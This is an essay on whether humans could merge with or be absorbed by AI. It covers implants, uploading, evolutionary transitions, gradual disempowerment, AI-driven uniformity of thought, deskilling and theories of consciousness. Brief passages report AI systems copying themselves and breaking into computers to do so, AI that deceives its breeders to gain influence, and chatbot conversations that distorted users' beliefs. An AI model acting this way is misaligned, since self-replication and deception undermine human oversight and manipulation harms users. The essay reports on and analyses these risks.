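Some striking evidence supports the idea of a common method. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of young ferrets (not kittens, as Sotala and Valpola say) to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that part developed responses to images. Mice with an added gene for another light-sensitive pigment learned to distinguish more colours. But later studies of gene activity have found that cell types differ between areas of the human cortex, and adult brains seem less flexible than these young animals' brains. Hunter Schone, Tamar Makin and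 colleagues scanned three people before and after arm amputations and reported in 2025 that the brain's map of the missing hand had barely changed. That stability helps paralysed people use implants years after an injury, because the signals for moving the hand are still there, but it is less helpful if adult cortex has to reorganise itself around a new device.

It seems too confident to assume that scientists understand consciousness. Sotala and Valpola's account of attention is still influential. In it, areas of cortex compete with and support each other until most of them represent the same thing. They add that an exocortex would become part of the mind if it followed the same rules and had enough connections. But it isn't clear that these rules are what make experiences conscious. In 2025 a large collaboration tested two leading theories of consciousness on 256 people, and the results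 challenged both. An exocortex could therefore exchange information well with a brain without sharing its experience, and its designers might be unable to tell.

The evidence for gradual takeover comes from living brains. Memories that first depend on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, come to rely more on the cortex over time, and people can sometimes compensate for slow damage to large areas. Nobody has shown a memory moving into a machine. The closest result came from a hippocampal implant that Robert Hampson and colleagues tested in 2018. The implant recorded firing patterns when patients formed memories successfully, then stimulated the hippocampus with similar patterns. This improved memory by about 35%, but the memories stayed in the patients' brains.

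Sotala and Valpola admit that they leave out many practical details, and they mean only to show that joining minds is possible in principle. Their argument is reasonable for that purpose. It gives much less support to their view that the problem of closing the gap in connections is "merely one of scaling up", because it is also hard to know what to send and where. Someone might use an exocortex for years and gain only a very fast way to search for information.

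### Mind uploading

Mind uploading would simulate a brain on a computer instead of operating on a living one. The usual proposal has three stages. First, technicians preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and scan them with electron microscopes. Software then traces every neuron and connection through the images. Finally, a computer simulates how the neurons affect one another, and the simulation is connected to a real or virtual body and surroundings. The slicing destroys the original brain, and whether the person would survive is a separate question. An exocortex offers a slower route, if it could take over from the brain as it aged.

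By 2025, the most complex brain that scientists had mapped completely was a fruit fly's, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. People spent roughly 33 person-years correcting the software's mistakes in that map. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain with 86 billion neurons would take about 20 million person-years, so human uploading would require almost fully automatic tracing. Researchers had also mapped about a cubic millimetre each of mouse and human cortex. The human sample produced 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes) of images. A whole human brain is more than a million times larger, so its images would fill well over a million petabytes.

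Better scanners and AI could plausibly overcome these problems of scale. It is harder to work out how much detail a simulation needs. A wiring map doesn't fully show how strongly each connection acts, how it changes with learning, or what the chemicals around the neurons are doing. Scientists have had a map of the 302 neurons of a tiny worm since 1986 and still can't reproduce everything it does from the wiring alone. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues had more success with flies, using a simple simulation built from the fly map to correctly predict many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. But predicting a feeding reflex is much easier than preserving someone's memories and character.

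Computing power may be the easy part of uploading a mind. If Carlsmith's estimate is right, a single advanced AI chip could match a brain's processing, provided that engineers knew which operations to run. An emulation that had to track individual molecules would need far more computing power. Nothing known about physics rules out uploading, but current brain maps give little basis for predicting when it might happen.

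Two minds running on the same computer could be connected without electrodes. Sotala and Valpola suggest that a link between neurons in two simulated brains might be essentially the same as a link within one brain. This would solve the bandwidth problem but not the translation problem, since nobody would know which neurons in one brain to connect to which in the other. Researchers could try many arrangements on copies and delete the failures, if the uploaded people agreed. Two fresh copies of the same person would be easier to join, because their neurons would match one for one until different experiences changed them.

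### Groups of copies

Copies of one mind might not need to connect their brains to act together. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that such copies could form groups so tightly coordinated that each member would sacrifice itself for the rest. An ordinary company has to watch for employees who are lazy, dishonest or about to leave. A group of copies could instead start from a mind whose loyalty someone had tested by running copies of it through simulated temptations. If members drifted from the group's aims, the group could delete them and restart from a saved version.

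Competition would favour minds willing to be copied, deleted or joined with others. An uploaded worker could use wages to rent computing power for another copy, which could start work immediately without a childhood or training. Sotala and Valpola imagine a worker who is a tenth of a percentage point better than the next best and doesn't mind being copied. Employers might copy that worker millions of times and never copy the runner-up. If people who don't mind being deleted or joined are also cheaper to employ, they could come to outnumber everyone else, even if most people alive before uploading would have refused to live that way.

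Identical minds do not automatically agree. Two copies of a selfish person both want the same house, and each has a reason to cheat the other. To cooperate reliably, the copies would have to care more about the group, or about some goal in the world, than about themselves. Shulman expected selection to favour such minds. He thought their coordination could help solve global problems, but could also make it easier for them to override human values.

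A group of this kind would have very high rational unity and no experiential unity. Each copy would still feel its own pain and think its own thoughts, but the group could delete it whenever another copy was more useful. In that respect, the copies would have lost their separate standing even though none of their minds had been joined.

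## Could people be absorbed without any implant?

People with ordinary brains might also lose their separate standing, through software they already use. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg ask whether people and AI could become parts of a single organism. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that markets and governments could stop serving people once AI does people's work. Neither possibility requires a superintelligence or an AI that wants to absorb anyone.

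### How two microbes became one cell

Roughly two billion years ago, a microbe called an archaeon took in a bacterium, or perhaps the bacterium invaded it, and the two went on living together. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in the cells of animals, plants and fungi. A free-living bacterium usually has thousands of genes, but human mitochondria have 37. Most of the genes they depend on are now in the cell's nucleus, so a mitochondrion can't survive for long on its own.

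Biologists use the term "transition in individuality" for an evolutionary change in which independent organisms become parts of a new organism that reproduces as a whole. This happened when single cells formed animals and when solitary insects formed colonies with queens.

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, explains that the combined unit must itself evolve by natural selection, so living or working closely together is not enough. Combined units therefore have to differ from one another, reproduce, and pass on the traits that affect their success. Honeybee colonies meet this test because they differ, they found new colonies, and a new colony resembles the old one, as its bees descend from the same line of queens. Human societies differ and compete, but they don't have offspring in this sense. Rainey compares one society replacing another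 to grey squirrels replacing red squirrels in Britain.

An equation that animal breeders use makes the need for inheritance clear:

R = h² × S

S is how far the parents exceed the population average in some trait, h² is the fraction of that difference their offspring inherit, and R is the resulting change in the average. Suppose someone scores people from 0 to 100 on how closely they work with an AI assistant, and those who have children score 10 points above average. If h² is 0.3, the next generation's average rises by 3 points. If children inherit nothing about the partnership, h² is zero and the average does not change, however many children the heaviest users have.

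Partners that don't yet reproduce together can get help from outside, which biologists call scaffolding. Rainey describes an experiment with two strains of bacteria, one glowing green and one red, in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours, researchers discarded half the communities and used samples from each remaining one to start two new ones. When they discarded communities at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an even mixture, both strains survived.

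Rainey expects that with further selection the strains would evolve ways to stay together unaided, and mathematical models support this prediction. But the experiment showed only that selection can keep two partners together while someone enforces the rules.

### Three ways AI could become part of an organism

Rainey and Hochberg applied this theory to AI in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, a September 2025 opinion article in PNAS. The blogger Bownds (2025) reproduces its opening, which describes a hypothetical worldwide AI that is "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function". In a longer excerpt that C C (2025) posted on a science forum, the AI coordinates people's behaviour, memory and decisions, while people supply energy, bodies and children.

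This looks much like the global brain, and it has a problem as evolutionary theory. Natural selection needs a population, and a single worldwide system would have no rivals or offspring. Bownds reads the article as suggesting that cultures that now compete could later compete as combinations of culture and AI. These combinations would be rivals, but they would still have to reproduce.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, is more careful about this, and separates three routes.

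In the scenario closest to the present, AI lasts for generations without reproducing. Companies keep retraining it, so it retains improvements, and it influences which people prosper and have children. Human evolution could then favour people who fit in with the AI. Dairy farming similarly spread genes that let adults digest milk, but it did not turn farmers and cows into one organism. Rainey accepts that lasting AI would mostly fall short of such a transition for the same reason, though he describes a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only in conjunction with particular AI systems.

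AI could also form its own lineages by copying itself with variations that later copies inherit. If people and these lineages came to depend on each other, they could unite as the archaeon and the bacterium did. But their interests might diverge, so the partnership would need a way to restrain cheats.

Rainey's clearest candidate for a transition is AI that parents pass to their children. If a law required everyone to have an AI device and to copy its contents, including what it had learned from its owner, to a device for each child, AI would be passed down through families. Pairs of people and devices would then differ, reproduce and pass on their joint traits without genetic engineering or brain surgery.

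Today's systems meet some of the conditions for these routes.

| Condition | Do today's systems meet it? |
|---|---|
| The AI persists and keeps its improvements | Yes, because companies retrain and update it |
| It affects who has children | Plausibly, for instance through dating apps, but the size of the effect is unknown |
| Pairs of people and AI differ from each other | Partly, since people have different histories with the same few models |
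| A person and an AI reproduce as a pair | No |
| Children inherit their parents' AI | Only loosely, through shared devices, apps and subscriptions |
| AI copies itself and passes on variations that selection can act on | Not as an established population outside human control |

Researchers disagree about how close AI is to evolving by itself. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, and others in which they broke into computers to make the copies. Eörs Szathmáry helped found the study of major transitions in evolution, so his concern carries some weight. But natural selection needs variation, which identical copies lack, and Müller and colleagues themselves say that the copying is not yet a result of evolution.

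According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), Rainey uses evolutionary theory to work out how people could recognise such a transition if it occurred. The Society, which funds his institute, says he is not predicting that one will occur. His 2023 article made a stronger claim, calling transitions of this kind "imminently realizable".

### Who would be the mitochondrion?

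In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey suggests that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, while AI handled information and control. Mitochondria descend from the bacterium, which became the cell's power supply. The archaeon's line gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the cell's genes and regulates the rest of the cell. Although people invented AI, selection would act on the combined organism regardless of which part came first.

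The comparison can also suggest that AI would lose its independence to human society. In the complex cell, the host took control and the newcomer lost its independence, and here human society is the host and AI is the newcomer. Rainey would reply that control goes to whichever part is better placed to coordinate the whole, and AI is already good at storing and sending information. That is reasonable, but it means we can't use the history of one cell to predict whether people or AI would end up in charge.

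The history of mitochondria shows that a part can be essential to a system and still have no say in it. An animal would die within minutes if all its mitochondria failed, but mitochondria can't use this to bargain. People can bargain because they know what they want and can agree to act together, as power station workers do when they strike. To end up like mitochondria, people would have to lose the ability to organise or to form aims of their own. Mitochondria lost 99% of their genes, but people could lose these abilities without any genetic change.

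A mitochondrion also has no life of its own to miss. In *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025), Hochberg says a transition would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier ones produced more complex and stable forms of life. That describes how the whole organism fared. A body can thrive while millions of its cells die every second, and we don't usually consider whether this is good for the cells.

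An organism made of people and AI need not have a mind of its own either. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that a group can evolve as a unit without thinking as one. He describes five levels of integration. At the lowest, people could remove the AI without reorganising how they think. At the second, which is common today, AI helps people organise information but they keep their own goals and judgement. He regards the third, stable routines in which each side continually adjusts to the other, as still emerging, and the fourth, shared records that shape both sides' future behaviour, as possible in some workplaces. Nobody has established the highest level, in which a person and an AI jointly maintain and revise the same memories and ideas. On Danaher and Petersen's scales, a transition in individuality could therefore happen without any experiential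 unity.

### Companies that copy themselves

Rainey's example of companies is easier to imagine than a law about children's devices. Companies already vary and compete, but they rarely reproduce. A new company may hire a rival's staff and copy its methods, but much of what made the rival successful is in people's heads and gets lost.

Suppose a company's AI holds its routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions. The owners could copy the AI to another city, where it would recruit and train new people. The new business would resemble the old one, and if it did well, it could produce more businesses like it. Market competition would then favour businesses that copied themselves reliably. Rainey thinks such businesses would probably select, train and keep people according to how well they complied with the AI.

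Fast-food chains already do a modest version of this with manuals and standard equipment. AI could extend such procedures to work that now takes judgement, such as deciding whom to promote. Even then, employees could leave. They would be much closer to absorption if every available employer used the same system and nobody could earn a living outside it.

Companies also don't have to wait for human generations, since an AI company could open a branch in a week. The bacterial experiment ran 35 rounds in 70 days. At about 27 years per human generation, the same number of rounds would take families roughly 950 years.

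### How well does the comparison hold?

Human generations are long, which makes it hard for selection to act on AI that parents pass to their children. Companies replace their models every few months, so a child's assistant would probably have more in common with other children's assistants than with the one the child's parents grew up with. Central updates would keep erasing the differences between families that selection needs. A family's stored conversations might survive the updates, but they would have to consistently raise or lower the number of children people had for centuries. Both AI and human reproduction may change beyond recognition in that time.

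AI also evolves under supervision. The philosopher Maarten Boudry compares its development to dog breeding, in which people select against aggression. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* defines an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this standard, today's AI is mostly domesticated, because companies decide which models to train, copy and delete.

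Müller and colleagues reply that breeding can go wrong too. Breeders have to judge a complex AI by its behaviour, and their tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. An AI that deceives its breeders could also gain influence over them. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but they disagree about how near it is. Rana and Singh (2026) note in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators have no measurable way to tell when a system's ability to evolve is great enough to need special controls.

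Domesticating AI does less to ease the fear of absorption than it seems to, because a tame AI need not make its users any freer. A company could keep perfect control over its AI and still breed it to make customers dependent, since dependent customers keep paying.

People can change the institutions that a transition relies on. A parliament could refuse to pass Rainey's device law, or repeal it. The bacterium had no comparable protection and couldn't see what was happening to it. Repeal would get harder, though, as people came to need their devices, which is how Rainey expects the scaffolding to become unnecessary. Institutions could also do harm. Rainey worried in 2023 that states or religious groups would use the devices to promote their own goals.

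Critics have asked why this argument applies to AI and not to hammers, since people and hammers have also influenced each other for a very long time, and parents can leave hammers to their children. Rainey answers that AI can learn from its owner and respond immediately, so dependence could grow much faster. That is a good reason to expect dependence but a weaker reason to expect a new organism, because the AI's ability to learn doesn't make a person and an AI reproduce together.

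The comparison with organisms is most useful as a warning that parts of a larger system can lose their independence without anyone planning it or fighting over it. Human evolution is far too slow for such a change to matter to anyone now alive, but institutions could change much sooner.

### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. People deliberately influence these systems by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and the systems can't work without people. A government that starves its population loses its soldiers and taxpayers, whatever its leaders think about human rights.

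AI could weaken both kinds of influence. In the economy, it might happen like this:

1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most work, including management.
2. Companies that insist on human judgement lose business to companies that don't.
3. Less income goes to workers, so people have less to spend and producers have less reason to please them.
4. Companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.
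5. People have less money and political influence with which to reverse the change.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, pay for work has stayed at around 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Income and payroll taxes, which fall mostly on earnings from work, raise more than four-fifths of US federal revenue. If the government came to rely on taxes from AI companies instead, it would have less reason to care whether its citizens were healthy, educated or content.

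The change could begin before AI was able to do the work. A student who expects AI to replace translators may not learn languages, and a company that expects the same may not train translators. In a few years there would be fewer good translators, which would look like a reason to use AI.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, through shares or government payments, but they have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs.

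Relative disempowerment is close to absorption through dependence, because people would live comfortably inside a system that others, or nobody, directed. Absolute disempowerment is closer to being shut out of the system, because the economy would no longer need or feed people. Rainey instead pictures people remaining as necessary as mitochondria, so the two warnings partly conflict. If AI continues to depend on people, they keep the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose, although they could still fail to use it if they had stopped making up their own minds.

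### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios leave out most of what makes societies change. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse. In history, people who dislike a change organise against it, and their opponents organise in turn. How people interpret a change matters as much as the change itself. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, if people expect to lose power to AI, that expectation might cause strikes, bans or political conflict long before AI could take over. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

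Events in 2026 give Jedlička some support, since even the heads of AI companies called for a slower pace. But Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and they answered that each institution people might use to resist would be under pressure from the others. A country that restricted AI to protect jobs could fall behind its rivals, and voters might get their information about the restrictions from AI. Jedlička shows that disempowerment is not inevitable, but Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that it is. He doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and a violent conflict over AI could do great harm without preserving human control.

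Another objection is that plenty of people keep their influence without working. Pensioners produce little for the market, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway earns a lot from oil and gas, and its government still answers to its citizens. However, younger workers pay for pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil. Several other oil states, where rulers could fund the state without taxing people, have remained dictatorships. These cases suggest that people should secure their political rights before the economy stops needing their work.

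Obedient AI might also strengthen people's influence. If everyone had an assistant that understood tax law and faithfully argued their case, ordinary citizens could challenge companies and officials in ways they can't now. Kulveit and colleagues reply that making each AI follow its designer's intentions is not enough. A company's AI can do exactly what the company wants and still help push people out of the economy. Even a loyal personal assistant protects its owner's influence only if the owner has wishes of their own for it to act on, which depends on how using AI affects people's thinking.

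### Does AI make people think alike?

Different AI models give very similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 real requests that have many good answers, and compared models on a sample of 100. They had each model answer each request 50 times, with settings that encourage variety, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, a model's own answers had an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of the requests. Answers from different models averaged roughly 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, nearly all were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver".

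Despite the title, this was a study of AI output, and its models have since been replaced by newer ones. It could not show that people who read about the river come to think of time that way. Its findings still affect both arguments in this section, in opposite directions. If every assistant gives similar advice, human-AI pairs differ less from one another, and natural selection has less variation to act on. But someone who distrusts one assistant's advice and consults another will probably hear the same thing, and may take that as confirmation.

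In experiments, help from AI has made people's writing more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write very short stories in a 2024 experiment, some of them with ideas from AI. Judges thought the AI-assisted stories were better, but those stories were also more like one another. In 2025 Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha had 118 people in India and the United States write about subjects such as food and festivals, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans', for example in how they described their own food.

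AI can change what people write without changing how they think. Qinghan Liu and colleagues examined this in *When ChatGPT Is Gone* (2024) by following 61 students through a week of creative tasks and testing them again after 30 days. The students who used ChatGPT were more creative only while they had it, but their ideas remained more alike even without it. This is the most direct evidence that AI can leave people thinking more alike, though it comes from a small group of students doing artificial tasks.

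Speech may be changing as well. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues analysed hundreds of thousands of academic talks on YouTube and found that after ChatGPT's release, speakers more often used words typical of its output, such as "delve". People have always picked up words from each other, though, and people who share a vocabulary can still disagree fiercely.

Some of the sameness is also easy to avoid. Yun Wan and Yoram Kalman repeated the story experiment in 2025 with plots from ten AI "personas" that had different backgrounds and tastes. Stories based on these plots were as varied as stories people wrote alone. Companies could build such variety into their products if customers preferred it to the single most agreeable answer.

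### Are people losing skills?

The best experiments on skill test people with AI and then again without it. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported on one involving nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

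Adults show a similar pattern. In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published an Anthropic experiment in which 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming tool. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Participants who asked the AI to explain things tended to do better than those who only had it write the code.

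Both experiments are about failing to learn. There is less evidence that experts lose skills they already have. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, when they also used AI on other patients, the figure was 22.4%. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to point out growths. But the study didn't assign patients at random, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop.

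A doctor who needs AI to spot a growth can still discuss with the patient what to do about it. Losing a skill becomes relevant to absorption when people need that skill to check the AI. In a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, 319 office workers described 936 occasions when they used AI at work. They reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves. These were their own impressions, and checking a reliable system less is often sensible.

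Few researchers have directly studied people handing over their judgement to AI. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, used AI to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could seriously distort someone's beliefs, replace their values with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. About 1 in 1,300 conversations carried a severe risk of distorting beliefs, and about 1 in 6,000 carried a severe risk of leading someone to act against their values. In some of the worst cases, people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and later regretted it.

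These rates are low, but Claude has many millions of conversations. Classifying single conversations would also miss someone who gave up a little more judgement each month, and it can't show what a person would have decided alone. Users generally rated the risky conversations higher than ordinary ones. Their ratings fell below average when there were signs that they had acted on the AI's judgement in place of their own, but stayed high when they had come to believe something false.

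## Would a person survive a merger?

Someone who hands their judgement over to an AI still exists afterwards, but someone whose brain became part of a larger mind might not. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) asks whether anyone would be conscious after an upload, and whether that conscious being would be the original person. Both questions apply to mergers. A merger could produce a system that talks and remembers but feels nothing, or a conscious mind that is a different person.

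### A theory that counts minds

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory in 2004 to explain why some physical systems are conscious. The theory includes a rule for counting the conscious subjects in a system, so it makes unusually definite predictions about mergers.

Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, begin with features that every experience seems to have. Experience is unified, since someone who reads the word "honeymoon" does not have one experience of "honey" and another of "moon". It is also definite, because it contains certain things and leaves out everything else. Tononi and Koch then ask what a physical system would need in order to have these features. For unity, they propose a quantity called integrated information, written Φ (the Greek letter phi). In outline, the calculation goes like this:

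1. Work out how the system's present state limits what its own past and future states could be.
2. Cut the connections between parts of the system, choosing the cut that makes the least difference.
3. Measure how much the cut changes those limits. That amount is Φ.

If the cut changes nothing, Φ is zero and the parts are separate things rather than a real whole. The calculation uses the weakest point, so two networks that are each tightly connected internally but joined by a thin link have a low Φ as a pair.

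Definiteness leads to the exclusion rule: when systems share parts, only the one with the most Φ is conscious. Two people in conversation influence each other, so the pair has some Φ, but each brain has far more. There are therefore two experiences, with no third belonging to the conversation. Tononi and Koch also describe five tiny networks with a Φ of 0.19 each, which together form a larger network with a Φ of 0.03, so only the five small ones count as subjects. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, use the same reasoning to conclude that groups of people and whole societies are not conscious.

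### Two brains and a growing link

Suppose Ana and Ben each have a brain with a Φ of 10, and engineers keep adding connections between the two brains. The numbers below are invented and leave out any effect the connections have on each brain's own Φ.

| Ana's brain | Ben's brain | The linked pair | Who is conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | Ana and Ben |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | Ana and Ben, perhaps with some similar sensations |
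| 10 | 10 | 9.9 | Ana and Ben |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | One subject that spans both brains |
| 10 | 12 | 11 | Ana and Ben |

Raising the pair's Φ from 9.9 to 10.1 might take very few extra connections, but it would reduce the number of subjects from two to one. At exactly 10, the rule gives no answer. In the last row, Ben's brain has the most Φ, which rules out the pair as a conscious system because the pair includes his brain. Ana's brain then overlaps with no other conscious system. A merger therefore requires the pair to have more Φ than either brain alone, not just more than their average.

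Christof Koch, a neuroscientist and Tononi's co-author, has described how this might feel. In a conversation published by Mind Matters, he says that below the threshold he would still be Christof but would see what the other person sees, much as in virtual reality. Above it, there would be one mind with four hemispheres, two mouths and four arms. His 2019 book, as quoted by GeekWire, says of the two people, "From your and my intrinsic perspective, we cease to exist." In organism.earth's *DMT and Integrated Information Theory*, he says that both are "gone".

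That conclusion goes further than the theory. Φ determines which system is conscious at a given moment, but not whether the new subject is a continuation of Ana, of Ben or of neither. According to Tononi and Boly, the main conscious system in a brain breaks up into tiny fragments during dreamless sleep, yet hardly anyone thinks sleep kills people. If engineers weakened the link until the pair's Φ was 3, there would be two subjects again. If one remembered Ana's childhood and the other Ben's, it would be strange to insist that both were new subjects.

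Nobody could watch for the threshold in practice either, because no one can calculate Φ precisely for anything as complicated as a brain.

### A brain and an ordinary computer

Tononi and Koch suspect that a conventional computer has almost no Φ, even if it runs a perfect simulation of a human brain. Each transistor connects to only a few others, so the machine would break down into many tiny systems instead of forming a large one. Tononi and Boly report a demonstration of this for a simple computer and say the result holds for computers of any size. In the Mindscape episode *Christof Koch on Consciousness and Integrated Information*, Koch points out that a simulated black hole does not suck in the programmer. He expects that an upload of his brain would imitate him perfectly, including his accent, but feel nothing.

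If a person merged with an AI on ordinary hardware, the brain and data centre together should have far less Φ than the brain alone, because Φ depends on a system's weakest point and a data centre would be full of weak points. The brain would therefore remain the only subject, and the AI could not draw the person into a larger experience, however fast the connection. Koch compares such a link to having a search engine in your head. The AI could still take over the person's decisions, since rational unity doesn't require shared experience.

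The same reasoning becomes alarming if the hardware replaces neurons instead of just connecting to them. As more of the brain's work moved to the computer, the conscious part would shrink, while the person went on talking and behaving as before. The theory does allow for some conscious machines. Engineers might build chips whose physical wiring resembles a brain's, and these could have a high Φ. Better software could not make up for the wrong wiring, because Φ depends on how the parts physically affect each other.

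### How much should anyone trust the rule?

The best evidence for the theory comes from a medical test in which doctors send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure how complex the electrical response is. The response is complex when people are awake or dreaming, and much simpler in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. Koch, who helped start a company to bring the test to hospitals, says it can reveal consciousness in patients who cannot respond. But the test supports only the broad idea that consciousness needs a brain whose parts interact in complicated ways, which other theories could accept, and it doesn't test the exclusion rule.

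Some critics object to what the theory counts as conscious. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large, simple grid of connected parts could have an enormous Φ. Tononi and Boly accept this, but reply that intuition is a poor guide and that the cortical areas involved in seeing space are arranged like grids.

The "unfolding" argument starts from the fact that, for any network with feedback, someone could in principle build a network without feedback that gives the same outputs, at least over a limited time. Under the theory, the copy has a Φ of zero, so the original could be conscious and the copy not, with no difference in behaviour to serve as evidence. Tononi and Boly answer that the argument assumes consciousness is a matter of what a system does. That is a fair reply, but accepting it means that a merged being's report that it felt wonderful would not settle whether it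 felt anything.

Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, argues against the exclusion rule. He argues that consciousness should depend only on the conscious thing itself, whereas having the most of anything also depends on what else is around. For example, the most attractive person at a party can lose that distinction when another guest arrives.

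His argument applies to Ana. Suppose she is part of a linked pair with a Φ of 11, so that she is no longer a subject in her own right. A simple device then replaces Ben and sends her brain the same signals his brain would have sent, at the same times. Everything inside Ana's brain happens just as before, yet she is now conscious, although she was not when the signals came from Ben.

Blackmon draws two further consequences. Malicious neuroscientists could remove someone's consciousness by building a larger system around their brain, without changing anything inside the brain. And anyone who knew they were conscious could deduce, without looking, that they were not part of any system with a higher Φ.

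The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch has proposed a way to keep the exclusion rule and still treat consciousness as intrinsic, by denying that consciousness is made up of more basic properties. Blackmon replies that this would not help, because Ana's consciousness would still depend on a comparison with something else. The rule could still be true, since consciousness might depend on surroundings in ways people find hard to accept. But Koch's prediction that Ana and Ben would vanish depends entirely on it. A theory that kept Φ as a measure of consciousness but dropped the rule could allow the pair to be conscious as a whole without either person disappearing.

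### Conscious wholes with conscious parts

If overlapping subjects are possible, linking Ana and Ben could produce three subjects: Ana, Ben and the pair. Functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on what the parts of a system do rather than what they are made of, seems to allow this. The philosopher Hilary Putnam added a condition to his early version of functionalism to stop a swarm of bees from counting as a single creature in pain, but he did not explain why such cases must be impossible.

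Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Materialists generally think a rabbit is conscious because of how its physical parts process information and respond to the world. The United States also takes in information, monitors and protects itself, and coordinates its responses. To show that a conscious being could be made of small, separate parts, Schwitzgebel imagines intelligent, mammoth-like aliens whose heads contain millions of insects instead of neurons. If such a creature could discuss its plans and feelings with us, denying that it is conscious because of the insects would look like prejudice. He doesn't claim to know that the United States is conscious, and a reader could take the argument as a reason to doubt materialism.

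On a view like this, becoming part of a conscious whole would not in itself end anyone's experience. If the United States were conscious, for example, Americans would notice nothing. Ana and Ben could disappear as separate subjects only if the link changed their brains so much that neither still worked as a mind of its own.

Blackmon thinks that something similar already happens in ordinary brains. His best evidence comes from the Wada test, in which doctors anaesthetise one half of the brain at a time before surgery. One patient described looking at objects and being unable to name them: "I had no words." A part of the brain that was still working must have noticed this loss, and to notice it, that part seems to need a memory of how things were before. Blackmon infers that this part was already conscious before the anaesthetic, within a larger conscious brain.

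Blackmon's conclusion is an inference from the patient's description, and there is another explanation. The conscious system could shrink to the working half of the brain when the anaesthetic takes effect and expand again when it wears off. Blackmon objects that the working half would then have false memories, or would remember what it was like to be something else. But a company's surviving branch can keep records of the whole company without ever having been the whole company. Memories in half a brain might work the same way, in which case the Wada test would not show which explanation is right.

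### Split brains and joined heads

Split-brain patients have had the connection between the two halves of their brain surgically cut. In classic experiments, researchers briefly showed these patients a word on the left of a screen, so that only the right half of the brain received it. Because the left half controls speech, the patients said nothing was there, but their left hand correctly picked out the matching object.

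Tononi and Koch go beyond these observations when they take it as known that such patients have two minds. They predict that if surgeons could weaken the connection between the brain's halves gradually, one mind would suddenly become two. But the same behaviour could come from one mind with poor internal communication, or from one conscious half and one that works without awareness. The patients mentioned earlier who could respond with either hand to things anywhere in view are harder to explain if each half has its own mind. In daily life most patients seem to be one person, and their families have not treated the surgery as a death.

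Krista and Tatiana Hogan, the Canadian twins born joined at the head, are the closest natural example of two linked brains. A neural bridge connects their thalami, which relay sensory signals to the cortex, but each twin has her own cortex. When they were small, relatives noticed that one would try to scrape ketchup off her tongue while only her sister was eating it. When doctors covered one girl's eyes and flashed a light at the other, they recorded a response over the first girl's visual cortex.

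The recording is good evidence that signals cross the bridge, but it doesn't show that the twins share a single experience. Signals from one girl's eyes might produce two similar experiences, one in each cortex, just as two people can watch the same television. Or there might be one experience that belongs to both girls. Researchers couldn't easily use the recording or the twins' own descriptions to tell these possibilities apart, because either way each girl would say that she saw the light.

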